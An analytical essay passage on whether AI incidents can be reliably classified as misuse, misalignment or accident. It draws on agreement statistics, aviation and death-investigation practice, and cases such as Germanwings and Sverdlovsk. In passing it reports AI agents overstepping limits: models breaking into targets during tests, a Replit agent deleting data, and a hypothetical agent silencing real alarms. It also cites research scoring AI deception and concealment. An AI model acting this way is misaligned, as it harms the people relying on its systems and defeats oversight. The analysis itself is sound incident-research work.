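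If a careless engineer trained the same assistant on the same examples without noticing the flaws, the resulting model could be identical to the criminal's, though nobody would have misused anything. An investigator who had only the model could establish that it was misaligned, but would have to examine who chose the data, and why, to learn whether anyone wanted any of the harm. Further training might repair either model, while checks on who can fine-tune a model, and on what data, would matter more against the criminal.

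### How common are mixed cases?

Nobody can say with much confidence how many AI incidents fit more than one category. Wang and colleagues categorized 695 incidents, but they based their categories on what news reports showed and deliberately avoided inferring intentions. Their categories therefore can't be used to count how many of the incidents combine misuse with misalignment, or an accident with either.

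Their results show that overlap is hard to avoid even without judging intent. They used 12 kinds of breakdown and gave each incident every label that its sources supported. The five kinds that arise while an agent is working account for 692 labels (88 + 224 + 38 + 81 + 261). The other seven kinds each occur at least once, so there are more labels than the 695 incidents, and some incidents must have more than one label.

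The AI Incident Database records intent through the MIT codes, but its totals are no better as an estimate of mixed cases. The 1% of incidents with intent coded "other" are only those that the program did not label as intentional or unintentional. Incidents labelled both "AI" and "intentional" make up at least 13%, but probably include many scams that are plain misuse. Sidhu and colleagues say that nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to all of its records.

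The answer also depends on what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Anthropic counted seven test runs as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same target. OpenAI's case involved many agents over several days but usually counts as one incident.

Even when a company knows how many runs it examined, the rate of harmful runs can be misleading. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, across many models and tests in which internet access was possible. The rate was about one in five in the UK institute's test, which covered one model in one exercise with internet access switched on. Neither rate applies to the general use of AI agents.

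Public records are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared 36 entries with "agent" in the title across the two incident collections they used, and only six incidents appeared in both. They also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found that 8.2% belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, a third as many as it found.

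Well-known cases are a particularly poor guide to how common mixed incidents are. People discuss the Replit deletion and the Hugging Face break-in partly because their causes are disputed, so a list of famous incidents will overrepresent mixed ones. Several of the best-documented cases also come from two companies that chose to publish them, and from tests with safeguards switched off.

There is also a bias toward undercounting mixed cases, because most incidents get a news story but no investigation, and a short story tends to give one cause. The Anthropic break-ins looked like a configuration error until researchers spent weeks re-running the models. Many incidents now recorded as simple accidents or simple misuse might look different after a similar investigation. Estimating the share of mixed cases would require choosing incidents at random and investigating each as thoroughly as the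 famous ones.

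## Whether different people classify the same event alike

The conflicting headlines about the Hugging Face break-in are weak evidence about the categories, because headline writers don't work from agreed definitions. To test the categories, researchers have to give several people the same cases and definitions, have them label the cases independently, and count how often the labels match.

### Kappa and alpha

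A raw percentage of matches is misleading, because two people who label cases at random will still match sometimes. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports. Each labels 60 of them misuse, 20 misalignment and 20 accident, and they agree on 75. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen misuse in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and matched on each of the other two labels in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders reached, is (0.75 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.55.

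That single figure can hide a lot. Here is one way the 100 labels might fall:

| | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: misalignment | Second coder: accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First coder: misuse** | 55 | 2 | 3 |
| **First coder: misalignment** | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| **First coder: accident** | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The coders agree on whether an incident was misuse in 90 of the 100 cases, for a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.55 across all three categories. But on the 35 incidents that neither coder called misuse, they agree on only 20, and kappa for misalignment against accident is about 0.14. The overall kappa therefore doesn't show that the coders identify misuse fairly consistently but barely distinguish misalignment from accident.

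Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic related to kappa that compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two coders and missing labels. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this convention to its own AI incident data.

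Neither measure shows that a label is correct. Two investigators who both believed the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked" would agree perfectly and could both be wrong.

### HFACS: good agreement on levels, less on causes

HFACS, an aviation scheme with four levels running from the crew's acts up to the organisation, has been tested for agreement between coders more than any AI scheme. The largest study is probably Ergai's *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2013). In it, 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course classified 95 causes from real accident reports, five for each of the scheme's 19 categories. They repeated the task two weeks later.

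Agreement was acceptable on all four levels. It was lower on the 19 categories, though still acceptable overall, and five fell below the minimum: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, and supervisory violation. The coders were slightly more consistent with their own earlier answers than with each other. In the journal version, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), who include both of the scheme's creators, concluded that HFACS is reliable.

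To tell a skill-based error from a decision error, coders must judge whether someone was following a routine or making a choice. To tell inadequate supervision from a supervisory violation, they must judge whether a manager knowingly broke a rule. Coders probably mixed up these pairs. If so, they could tell who had gone wrong more easily than what that person had been thinking. This matters for AI because intention also separates misuse, misalignment and accident, although having only three categories makes them look as broad as the HFACS levels. However, the two HFACS categories for rule-breaking by front-line workers were not among the five weak ones, so coders can apparently recognise a deliberate breach when the report describes it clearly.

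Independent evaluations of HFACS have been less favourable than those by its creators. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested the scheme in military air traffic control, with one group of controllers and another of human-factors specialists. Both groups had low consensus at the category level, even though the specialists knew the theory.

The sharpest dispute is over a version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System that the US Department of Defense extended with about 150 detailed "nanocodes", such as a pilot misdiagnosing an engine failure. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 trained military officers use it to classify one incident from an interview with someone involved. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, used a setup closer to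 a real investigation, with 204 aviation safety students in 30 simulated accident boards.

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers, most of which reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the review listed three studies of the nanocodes, including the two just described, as "reliable" when their own conclusions were less favourable. Those studies found acceptable agreement overall but not on the factors that caused the accident. They attributed the good overall figure to coders reliably rejecting codes that clearly did not apply.

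For example, suppose two investigators each pick five of 147 codes for a crash and have none in common. They agree on none of the causes, but their agreement is still 93% because it counts the 137 codes that neither of them picked.

By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers specifically examined whether coders agreed, and five of those found HFACS unreliable. In a reply that appeared alongside Burnham's letter, Shappell, one of the scheme's creators, said that nanocodes are local additions and "are not HFACS". He thought it imprudent to discard the framework instead of cutting the number of codes. By then, the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground mishap because the coding was unreliable.

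Both sides have a point, since they are answering different questions. Shappell defends the broad structure, while Burnham asks whether an investigator can rely on the particular cause that a colleague recorded. Burnham's question matters more for choosing a remedy. Shappell also mentions in the reply that agreement tends to suffer when coders have to find the causes in a report before classifying them. This difficulty carries over to AI, because a person reading a news story about an AI agent has to find the causes, whereas Ergai's coders were given them.

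### Accident, suicide or undetermined

Death investigation is a closer parallel, because its classes also depend on intent. American medical examiners use five standard "manners" of death: natural, accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined. The physical cause often doesn't settle the manner. *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records* lists a gunshot wound as a typical cause of death under both suicide and homicide, intoxication under both accident and suicide, and multiple injuries under all three.

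*Accidents and undetermined deaths* tested whether experts would classify deaths the same way national registers had. Eight experts reviewed 600 deaths from 2008 in each of Norway, Sweden and Denmark: 200 registered as suicides, 200 as accidents or undetermined, and 200 as natural. They had the same documents as the registers, including death certificates and any autopsy or police reports.

The experts confirmed 69% of the registered accidents in Norway and Sweden and 78% in Denmark. They rarely decided that an accident had really been a suicide or a natural death. Mostly they moved it to "undetermined", which took about a quarter of the registered accidents in Norway and Sweden and 19% in Denmark. So the experts and the registers disagreed mainly about how much evidence it takes to call a death an accident. (The comparison is between experts and registers, so it doesn't tell us how often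 two experts would agree with each other.)

I expect the same pattern with AI incidents. "Accident" is the natural label when nobody has found evidence of intent, and a coder with no "undetermined" option will probably use it for cases that nobody has looked into. Two coders who share that habit will agree on those cases, which will make the accident category look more solid than it is.

Rules can also produce agreement when the facts are unclear. In the US National Violent Death Reporting System, trained staff read all the documents on a death and assign its manner. According to *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, the system's report for 2022, the documents rarely conflict, but when they do, staff go by the preponderance of the evidence. If two documents list suicide and one lists undetermined intent, staff record the death as a suicide.

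The same rules settle several scenarios that could easily divide people:

- Someone meant to injure themselves but not to die.
- Someone meant to die, changed their mind, and died anyway.
- Someone took a deadly risk with no clear wish to be hurt. The *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* report for 2014 gives Russian roulette as the example.

All three count as suicide. The Russian roulette rule is in effect a rule about recklessness, and the AI categories have no such rule. A similar rule for AI might count an operator as a misuser if she knew the taps might run dry and went ahead. Coders would then agree about her more often, but the misuse total would include people who never wanted any harm, and anyone using that total would need to know the rule.

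### Agreement on AI incidents

Several groups have measured agreement on AI incidents, but most asked about technical causes or kinds of harm. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children by type of harm and by "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labelled incidents from the news using a version of the MIT codes for entity, intent and timing. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted 156 serious failures of a Microsoft service that runs AI models, and *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorted 50 failures of deployed systems by the layer at fault. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared incidents with companies' risk disclosures, checked a language model's labels against a person's.

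| Study | Incidents labelled twice | What was classified | Agreement | Did it code intent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Harm category | α = 0.73 | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Failure mode | α = 0.67 | In part, through "malicious use" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,285 | Entity, intent, timing, risk level and domain | κ = 0.74 for all together | Yes |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 100 | Kind of harm, who suffered it and who was responsible for the system | κ = 0.92 | No |
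| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 | Four technical causes | κ = 0.89 | No |
| Bajaj | 20 | Six kinds of system failure | κ = 1.00 | No |

The two schemes that involve intent scored 0.67 and 0.74, well below the schemes for technical causes. But Jiao and colleagues' harm categories, which don't involve intent, scored only 0.73, so the table alone doesn't show that intent causes the disagreement. The details of their study give better evidence. Their coders agreed more about what harm a child had suffered than about how it came about. They agreed least when distinguishing breaches of a setting's norms from breaches of its regulations, and improper use from malicious use. The second distinction is close to the one between accident and misuse. Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

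Their coders also had to choose one main failure mode per incident, even when reports described several. Of the 447 cases of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, they put 138 under violated norms, 100 under malicious use and 78 under breaches of governance rules. The cases may really differ, but a deepfake of a classmate can plausibly involve all three, so its category can depend on which failure the coder treats as the main one.

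The high figures for technical causes should also be read with caution. Ranganathan and colleagues' kappa of 0.89 comes from relabelling only 31 of the 156 incidents, and its margin of error runs from 0.75 to 1.00. They also report raw agreement of about 90%, which doesn't quite match that kappa. About 60% of their incidents belonged to one category and 20% to another, so chance agreement should be roughly 0.42, and 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.83. The "90%" may just be loose rounding, since agreement on 29 of the 31 incidents (94%) would give 0.89, and either kappa indicates good agreement.

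A tie-breaking rule probably helped. When an incident had several causes, the engineers recorded whichever one the incident summary mentioned first. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used a similar rule, choosing the most prominent category, and reports agreement of 0.93 on root causes after several rounds of labelling. Such rules make labels repeatable, but they also make them depend partly on how somebody wrote the summary.

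In Bajaj's study, Bajaj and an engineer who saw only the descriptions and definitions classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote one of the papers the study cites. With so few cases, perfect agreement is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about one in seven. The engineer flagged four incidents as borderline. In two of them, an AI system had invented legal advice or citations, so the mechanism belonged to one class and the legal consequences to another. Bajaj and the engineer both classified these two by their consequences.

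Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) handled the same kind of case differently in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. When a lawyer filed AI-invented material in court, they recorded both "hallucination" and "improper use", since the system had made something up and the lawyer hadn't checked it. Two coders labelled 499 incidents this way and met regularly to settle their disagreements, but the paper gives no agreement figure. Because the two teams classify such cases differently, their counts of "hallucinations" could not be compared even if each team were perfectly consistent.

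Language models now do some of this coding. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Anthropic models label the same sample of incidents. The models' agreement (kappa) was 0.88 to 0.90 on the kind of harm but only 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system, even though that is a factual question about responsibility. Two models from one company may share blind spots, so the check against a person is more informative than the check of one model against the other.

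Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest to testing these categories, since two experts judged whether a person or an AI system caused each incident and whether it was intentional. But the experts started from labels suggested by a language model, so they could agree just by both leaving a plausible suggestion unchanged. The kappa of 0.74 also covers all the kinds of label together, so agreement on intent alone could be much lower. And coders could choose only "intentional" or "unintentional", with no option for reports that left intent unclear.

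*The Agent Incident Registry* gives some idea of how often an event's classification is open to dispute. Its curators marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records, nearly a quarter. They calculated that the share of incidents with real harm, among those in which an agent acted, could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable cases were resolved. The paper reports no agreement figure because the second reviewer could see the first person's labels.

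### A direct test of the three categories

No published study seems to have asked people to sort the same incidents into misuse, misalignment and accident and measured how far they agreed. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) labels workplace incidents for "AI misalignment", but uses the term in a different sense, to mean that a system had the opposite trait to the one workers wanted, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical.

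The test would not be hard to run and would need two sets of cases. The first would be real incidents drawn at random from a public collection, since famous ones are unusually disputed. Each coder would get the same documents for each case, with no suggested labels. This set would show how often people agree in practice. The second would be invented cases in which the researchers change one fact at a time to see which facts affect the coders' classifications. In one version of the night at the water company, the operator's messages show that she wanted the taps to run dry, and in another they show that she only wanted a lower bill. The researchers could also vary whether the agent's log shows that the agent attributed the alarms to a fault, or that it knew they were real and silenced them anyway.

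The invented cases should also vary the damage while keeping everyone's intentions the same. James Reason warned that people tend to infer a terrible blunder from a terrible outcome. If coders call the same silenced alarm an accident when the water is off for an hour but misalignment when a patient dies, they are classifying the event by its severity.

Coders should include AI safety researchers, accident investigators and people from neither field, because a category that only one profession applies consistently is of limited use in a public database. Researchers would assign them at random to one of three forms:

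1. The names of the three categories with no definitions, which is how most people meet them.
2. Written definitions, with one label per case.
3. The same definitions, with a separate yes, no or "can't tell" for each.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) is a useful precedent for combining the last two. Its survey respondents read about an incident with an invented chatbot, select which of 14 failure modes might explain it, and then choose which of those explains it best. Two people who select the same failure modes but choose different best explanations understand the case in the same way and disagree only about emphasis, but a form that allowed only one label would not distinguish this from any other disagreement.

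For misalignment, scoring the strength of the evidence might work better than a yes-or-no label. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for deceptive behaviour by AI systems in public posts, scores each report out of 9 and keeps those with at least 5. A report gets 5 if there is clear, even if partial, evidence of behaviour that looks like misalignment or concealment, and mundane explanations are less plausible. With scores, researchers could tell whether coders read the evidence differently or read it alike but set different thresholds, as the Scandinavian experts and registers seem to have done.

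A hundred cases would be too few. In the worked example, the margin of error around a kappa of 0.55 runs from about 0.40 to 0.71, which includes both poor agreement and agreement good enough for tentative conclusions. With 400 cases, it narrows to between 0.48 and 0.63. Some coders should also repeat the task after two weeks, as Ergai's did, because there is little point in asking why people disagree with one another if they can't reproduce their own labels.

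The results should be reported separately for each pair of categories, for the reason shown by the nanocode dispute. I suspect people would agree fairly well on whether a case was misuse but poorly on whether it was misalignment or an accident, as in the table of 100 incidents above. News reports often describe what a fraudster wanted, but they seldom contain the evidence needed to tell whether an agent misread an alarm or ignored it. Anthropic had the full records of its own break-ins and still changed its explanation within six weeks. If I'm right, an incident database could keep its count of misuse and record the rest as "not misuse, cause unknown" until someone has examined the system.

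## How investigators of air crashes and disease outbreaks handle deliberate acts

Air crash investigators often start work before they know whether the crash was deliberate, because most of the job is the same either way. A suspicion of foul play mainly changes whom they have to tell and who has first claim on the evidence.

### The rules for air crashes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for air crash investigations in *Annex 13* (2024) to the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate. A cause can be an action, omission, event, condition or a combination of these, and naming one does not imply that anybody was at fault.

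ICAO defines "accident" mostly without regard to intent. The definition covers any flight on which the aircraft suffers serious structural damage or goes missing. Injuries alone don't count if people inflicted them on themselves or on each other, so a stabbing in the cabin is not an accident. But a pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain causes an accident, because he destroys the aircraft. The AI scheme uses "accident" as a conclusion about what people wanted, whereas aviation authorities apply the term before an investigation, to events that must be investigated.

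Under a separate clause, an investigator who learns or suspects that "an act of unlawful interference was involved", such as hijacking or sabotage, must make sure the security authorities know immediately. ICAO added this duty in 1975. The clause does not require the safety investigators to stop.

Two inquiries may then need the same physical evidence. If a court and the safety investigators both claim a flight recorder, ICAO suggests that a court official carry it to the laboratory, so that the court never loses custody. But the safety investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the safety investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations.

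*Title 49* of the U.S. Code sets out the handover in more detail. The NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash, normally has priority over other federal agencies. It must give up that priority to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds that circumstances "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act. The NTSB may still continue its own investigation. If a federal law enforcement agency merely suspects such an act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB must help preserve the evidence.

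The law therefore requires different amounts of proof for different steps. Preserving evidence disrupts little, so a suspicion that the crash was deliberate is enough. Changing who leads the inquiry is more disruptive and requires a reasonable indication, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator can treat a crash as possibly deliberate for one purpose without declaring it deliberate for all purposes.

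### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet and kept the door locked. About ten minutes later the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

France's air safety investigators, the BEA, had the voice recording by the day after the crash and soon suspected a deliberate act. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2016), the rules required them to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once but let them decide whether to continue the safety investigation. They continued it for almost a year.

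The BEA classified the crash as "deliberate flight into terrain", but much of its investigation concerned how a man with a serious mental illness had come to be flying. The co-pilot had recovered from a severe depression in 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014 he began to show symptoms again. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither he nor his doctors told the aviation authorities, and his employer did not receive all of his sick notes.

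The system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between medical checks. The BEA identified three likely reasons why this failed: the co-pilot probably feared losing the right to fly, he had no specific insurance against losing his income, and German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public outweighs medical confidentiality. The BEA's eleven recommendations therefore included better cover for pilots who lose their licences, more support programmes for pilots, and clearer rules for doctors. The BEA also found that information about similar earlier events was scarce and hard to obtain, so it asked for routine analysis of cases in which pilots become incapacitated in flight.

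Insurance was probably the least controversial idea. According to Carrier Management (2016), the BEA's head said that the French nuclear and railway industries had partly solved the same problem with insurance, and that some airlines already paid pilots whom doctors had declared unfit. France's largest pilots' union opposed loosening confidentiality. So did Johann Reuss of Germany's accident investigation agency, who told the Associated Press that the law did not need to change and suggested checklists for doctors, as the Daily Herald reported. German doctors could already break confidentiality if there was a concrete danger, but the BEA thought they feared losing their jobs or going to prison if they did so unnecessarily.

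The same fear may have limited what the investigators could learn. The doctors who had treated the co-pilot refused to speak to them, citing medical privacy. Even when investigators do not assign blame themselves, they can't promise witnesses that nobody else will blame them.

The locked door had also made the crash possible. After hijackers used airliners as weapons in 2001, regulators required cockpit doors strong enough to keep intruders out. That safeguard relied on there being no attacker at the controls, but on this flight there was one, and the door kept the captain out.

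Three days after the crash, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, responded to that gap by recommending that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. The recommendation was never binding at the European level. In July 2016, EASA let each airline decide, based on its own risk assessment, whether to keep the procedure, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. On 18 May 2026, EASA (2026) revised its advice again and made having two people in the cockpit the preferred approach.

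EASA now gives a different reason, which is to ensure that a pilot's incapacitation while alone in the cockpit does not lead to a loss of control. A second person can open the door or call for help whether the pilot has had a stroke or has locked the captain out. That person may not be able to overpower a determined pilot, so the measure probably works better against illness than against a deliberate act. Still, an airline can adopt it without predicting which of the two it will face.

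### EgyptAir 990

The cause of the EgyptAir crash was much harder to agree on. On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Because it crashed in international waters, Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, was responsible for the investigation. Egypt delegated it to the NTSB the same day.

The American and Egyptian investigators had the same recordings and wreckage. Learmount compared the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) with the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* and observed that their conclusions agreed only on the path of the flight. The two reports disagreed about nearly every important piece of evidence.

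| Evidence | NTSB | Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nose dropped soon after someone switched off the autopilot | The relief first officer, alone in the cockpit, pushed it down | Two actuators on the right elevator, part of the tail that controls pitch, may have jammed |
| The left and right elevators later moved in opposite directions | The captain had returned and was pulling up while the first officer pushed down | The right side was jammed, and someone was pulling up with the left |
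| Someone cut the fuel to both engines | The first officer did so, which made recovery harder | Warning lights may have suggested that the engines had failed, and the restart procedure begins by cutting the fuel |
| The first officer quietly repeated "I rely on God" | He showed no surprise and did not call for help | Egyptians commonly use the phrase to ask for help with a task |
| Parts of the right elevator's controls had sheared | No failure in the elevator system caused the dive | Some parts probably broke before the plane hit the water |

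The NTSB has the stronger case. It found no mechanical failure that reproduced the recorded movements, and calculated that the crew could have recovered from the four failures it studied in depth. The first officer also didn't answer when the captain asked what was happening, and kept pushing down after the captain asked him to pull. The Egyptian authority objected that the simulations relied on faulty data from Boeing, but it called a double jam only a "plausible cause" that it could not confirm. It also did not rule out that the first officer had been trying to avoid an unknown object.

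Both countries had a stake in the finding, because blaming the pilot would hurt Egypt's national airline and blaming the plane's elevators would hurt an American manufacturer. The Egyptian investigators complained that the NTSB ignored their input and refused further tests.

They also argued at length against what they called the "deliberate act theory", but the NTSB did not adopt that theory. It had recordings of what the first officer did, and it gave his control inputs as the probable cause, but it wrote that it had not determined the reason for them. Someone investigating an AI incident could likewise establish that an agent silenced an alarm and leave open why it did so.

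The dispute over who should lead the inquiry began long before these reports. On 15 November 1999, James Hall, then NTSB chairman, met the FBI's director to tell him that the crash might be deliberate. Hall cited the clause in Annex 13 when he explained this to reporters four days later (USIS Washington File, *Air Safety Board Chief Criticizes US and Egyptian Media Coverage*, 1999). The FBI was ready to take over. The Egyptian government called this a rush to judgement (Simeone, *Egypt Air 990*, Voice of America, 1999). The Egyptians, the NTSB and the FBI then agreed that more work was needed before the FBI could take the lead.

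The FBI investigated anyway, and hundreds of federal agents and other experts were working on the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Playing Key Role in EgyptAir Crash Inquiry*. American officials thought the FBI was better off without the lead, because Egyptian objections to a criminal investigation could have blocked the background checks it needed in Egypt. An FBI spokesman said it made no difference to agents in the field who formally led the inquiry. Here, labeling the crash a criminal case early would have reduced cooperation with investigators for little benefit.

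Publicity also did some damage. Simeone's report repeated a claim that a crew member had said "I have made my decision" before putting his fate in God's hands. The NTSB's later account of the final minutes contains no statement about a decision, and its translators changed the religious phrase to "I rely on God". Hall had warned that leaked quotations could be "flat out wrong". Suspecting intent can change how people hear an ambiguous sentence, which is a good reason to settle the wording before arguing about motives.

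The NTSB made no safety recommendations in its EgyptAir report. The BEA made eleven in its Germanwings report, although it was much surer of what the pilot had intended. The difference is probably due in part to what each agency could find out about the pilot's life, but the BEA's report shows that investigators can still recommend safety changes after finding that a crash was deliberate.

Such investigations do sometimes end early. In March 2026, ICAO changed Annex 13 after several crashes in which investigators suspected unlawful interference. Some countries had stopped safety investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and the final reports came late or never appeared. The new guidance, which applies from November 2028, suggests that a country with a conflict of interest hand the investigation to another country or invite outside observers.

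### The Boeing 737 MAX

When two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, there was no sign of hijacking or sabotage, so nobody needed to hand over either investigation. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Before the first crash, Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual.

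Several bodies then took up different parts of the story.

| Body | What it examined | What it concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia's safety investigators | The Lion Air crash | Nine factors contributed, including reliance on one sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and a badly calibrated replacement part |
| Ethiopia's safety investigators | The Ethiopian Airlines crash | MCAS, acting on false sensor data, drove the nose down |
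| A committee of the US House of Representatives | How the plane won approval | Boeing made faulty assumptions under commercial pressure, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised it too weakly |
| The US Justice Department | What Boeing told the FAA | Two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS |

Investigators disagreed about the Ethiopian crash even though intent was not in question. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a central part, but thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. It also thought a bird had probably damaged the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault. As with EgyptAir, the country that built the plane and the country whose airline flew it tended to emphasise each other's failings.

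The 737 MAX crashes were accidents by any of the usual definitions, since nobody wanted them, but that label leaves out the deception that preceded them. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The group did not learn in time that MCAS could operate at low speeds, and the FAA left MCAS out of its training report. In James Reason's terms, the deception was closer to a violation than to sabotage, because the pilots intended to mislead the FAA but not to cause any deaths.

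Under the 2021 settlement, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing for criminal conspiracy to defraud the United States if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only person prosecutors had charged. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the settlement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December. In 2025 the department and Boeing reached a new agreement that avoided a prosecution and committed Boeing to more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he concluded that he lacked the authority to refuse, though he did not think dismissal served the public interest. Relatives of the dead asked an appeals court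 to overturn the dismissal.

O'Connor had also ruled in 2022 that the people who died were legally victims of Boeing's crime. He found that honest information would have led to better pilot training, which would have prevented the crashes. This finding is compatible with the Indonesian investigators' nine factors, because a court deciding whether someone is a victim needs to know whether the harm would have happened without the crime, while a safety investigator looks for every factor that contributed.

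Because the inquiries were separate, engineers could fix the software without waiting for a verdict on the deception. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required new pilot training and let the plane fly again in November 2020. That was before the first criminal settlement and five years before the dismissal.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Aviation investigators usually know at once that something has gone wrong, but in an outbreak even that may be unclear, since people catch diseases all the time. So outbreak investigators have to consider a natural origin as well as an accidental or deliberate release.

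An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military microbiology facility in the city. The KGB seized hospital records, and the Soviet government kept to its explanation for more than a decade.

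After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, the American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Sheep and cattle had died farther out along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Tainted meat would instead have infected people wherever it was sold and eaten, and mainly through the gut.

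The release itself was almost certainly an accident. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it, though he was not there. But the facility was part of a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised not to have when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the official explanation was a deliberate lie. A single label would capture only one of the missing filter, the illegal programme and the cover-up, which need quite different remedies. Better maintenance, for example, might have prevented the leak but would not have ended the illegal programme.

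### Telling natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks apart

Outbreak investigators start with the pattern of cases. They ask whether the disease is normal for the place and season, whether people fell ill at about the same time, and what those people ate, touched or breathed. In Sverdlovsk, the locations of the cases and the direction of the wind suggested a single airborne source.

Genetic evidence can help to distinguish a natural outbreak from a laboratory release, but it cannot show whether a release was accidental or deliberate, because the strain looks the same either way. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in southern England in 2007, the virus closely matched a 1960s strain that laboratories used but that no longer circulated among animals. Investigators also needed evidence of how the virus got out, and they traced the likely route to leaking drains at the nearby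 Pirbright research site.

Investigators usually need evidence about people to tell an accident from an attack, as medical examiners often do when they classify a death. In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, got salmonella poisoning, many of them from restaurant salad bars. Health officials considered sabotage but attributed the outbreak to unhygienic food handlers. A year later, criminal investigators found a matching strain in a laboratory belonging to a nearby religious commune. Commune members had contaminated the food to keep voters at home during a local election. The health officials had studied the outbreak competently, but salmonella spreads through salad in much the same way whether the contamination is deliberate or accidental.

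Doctors choose antibiotics according to the bacterium and how it entered the body, so the culprit's intentions make almost no difference to a patient's treatment. The origin can still matter indirectly, because it helps show who else is in danger. Inhaled anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing illness, so people downwind of a leak may need a long course of preventive antibiotics. Soviet officials did distribute antibiotics and vaccines in Sverdlovsk, but they warned the public about meat, so people could not learn from the warning that the danger had come through the air. If an outbreak was an attack, another could follow, which is a reason to tell the police before anyone is certain.

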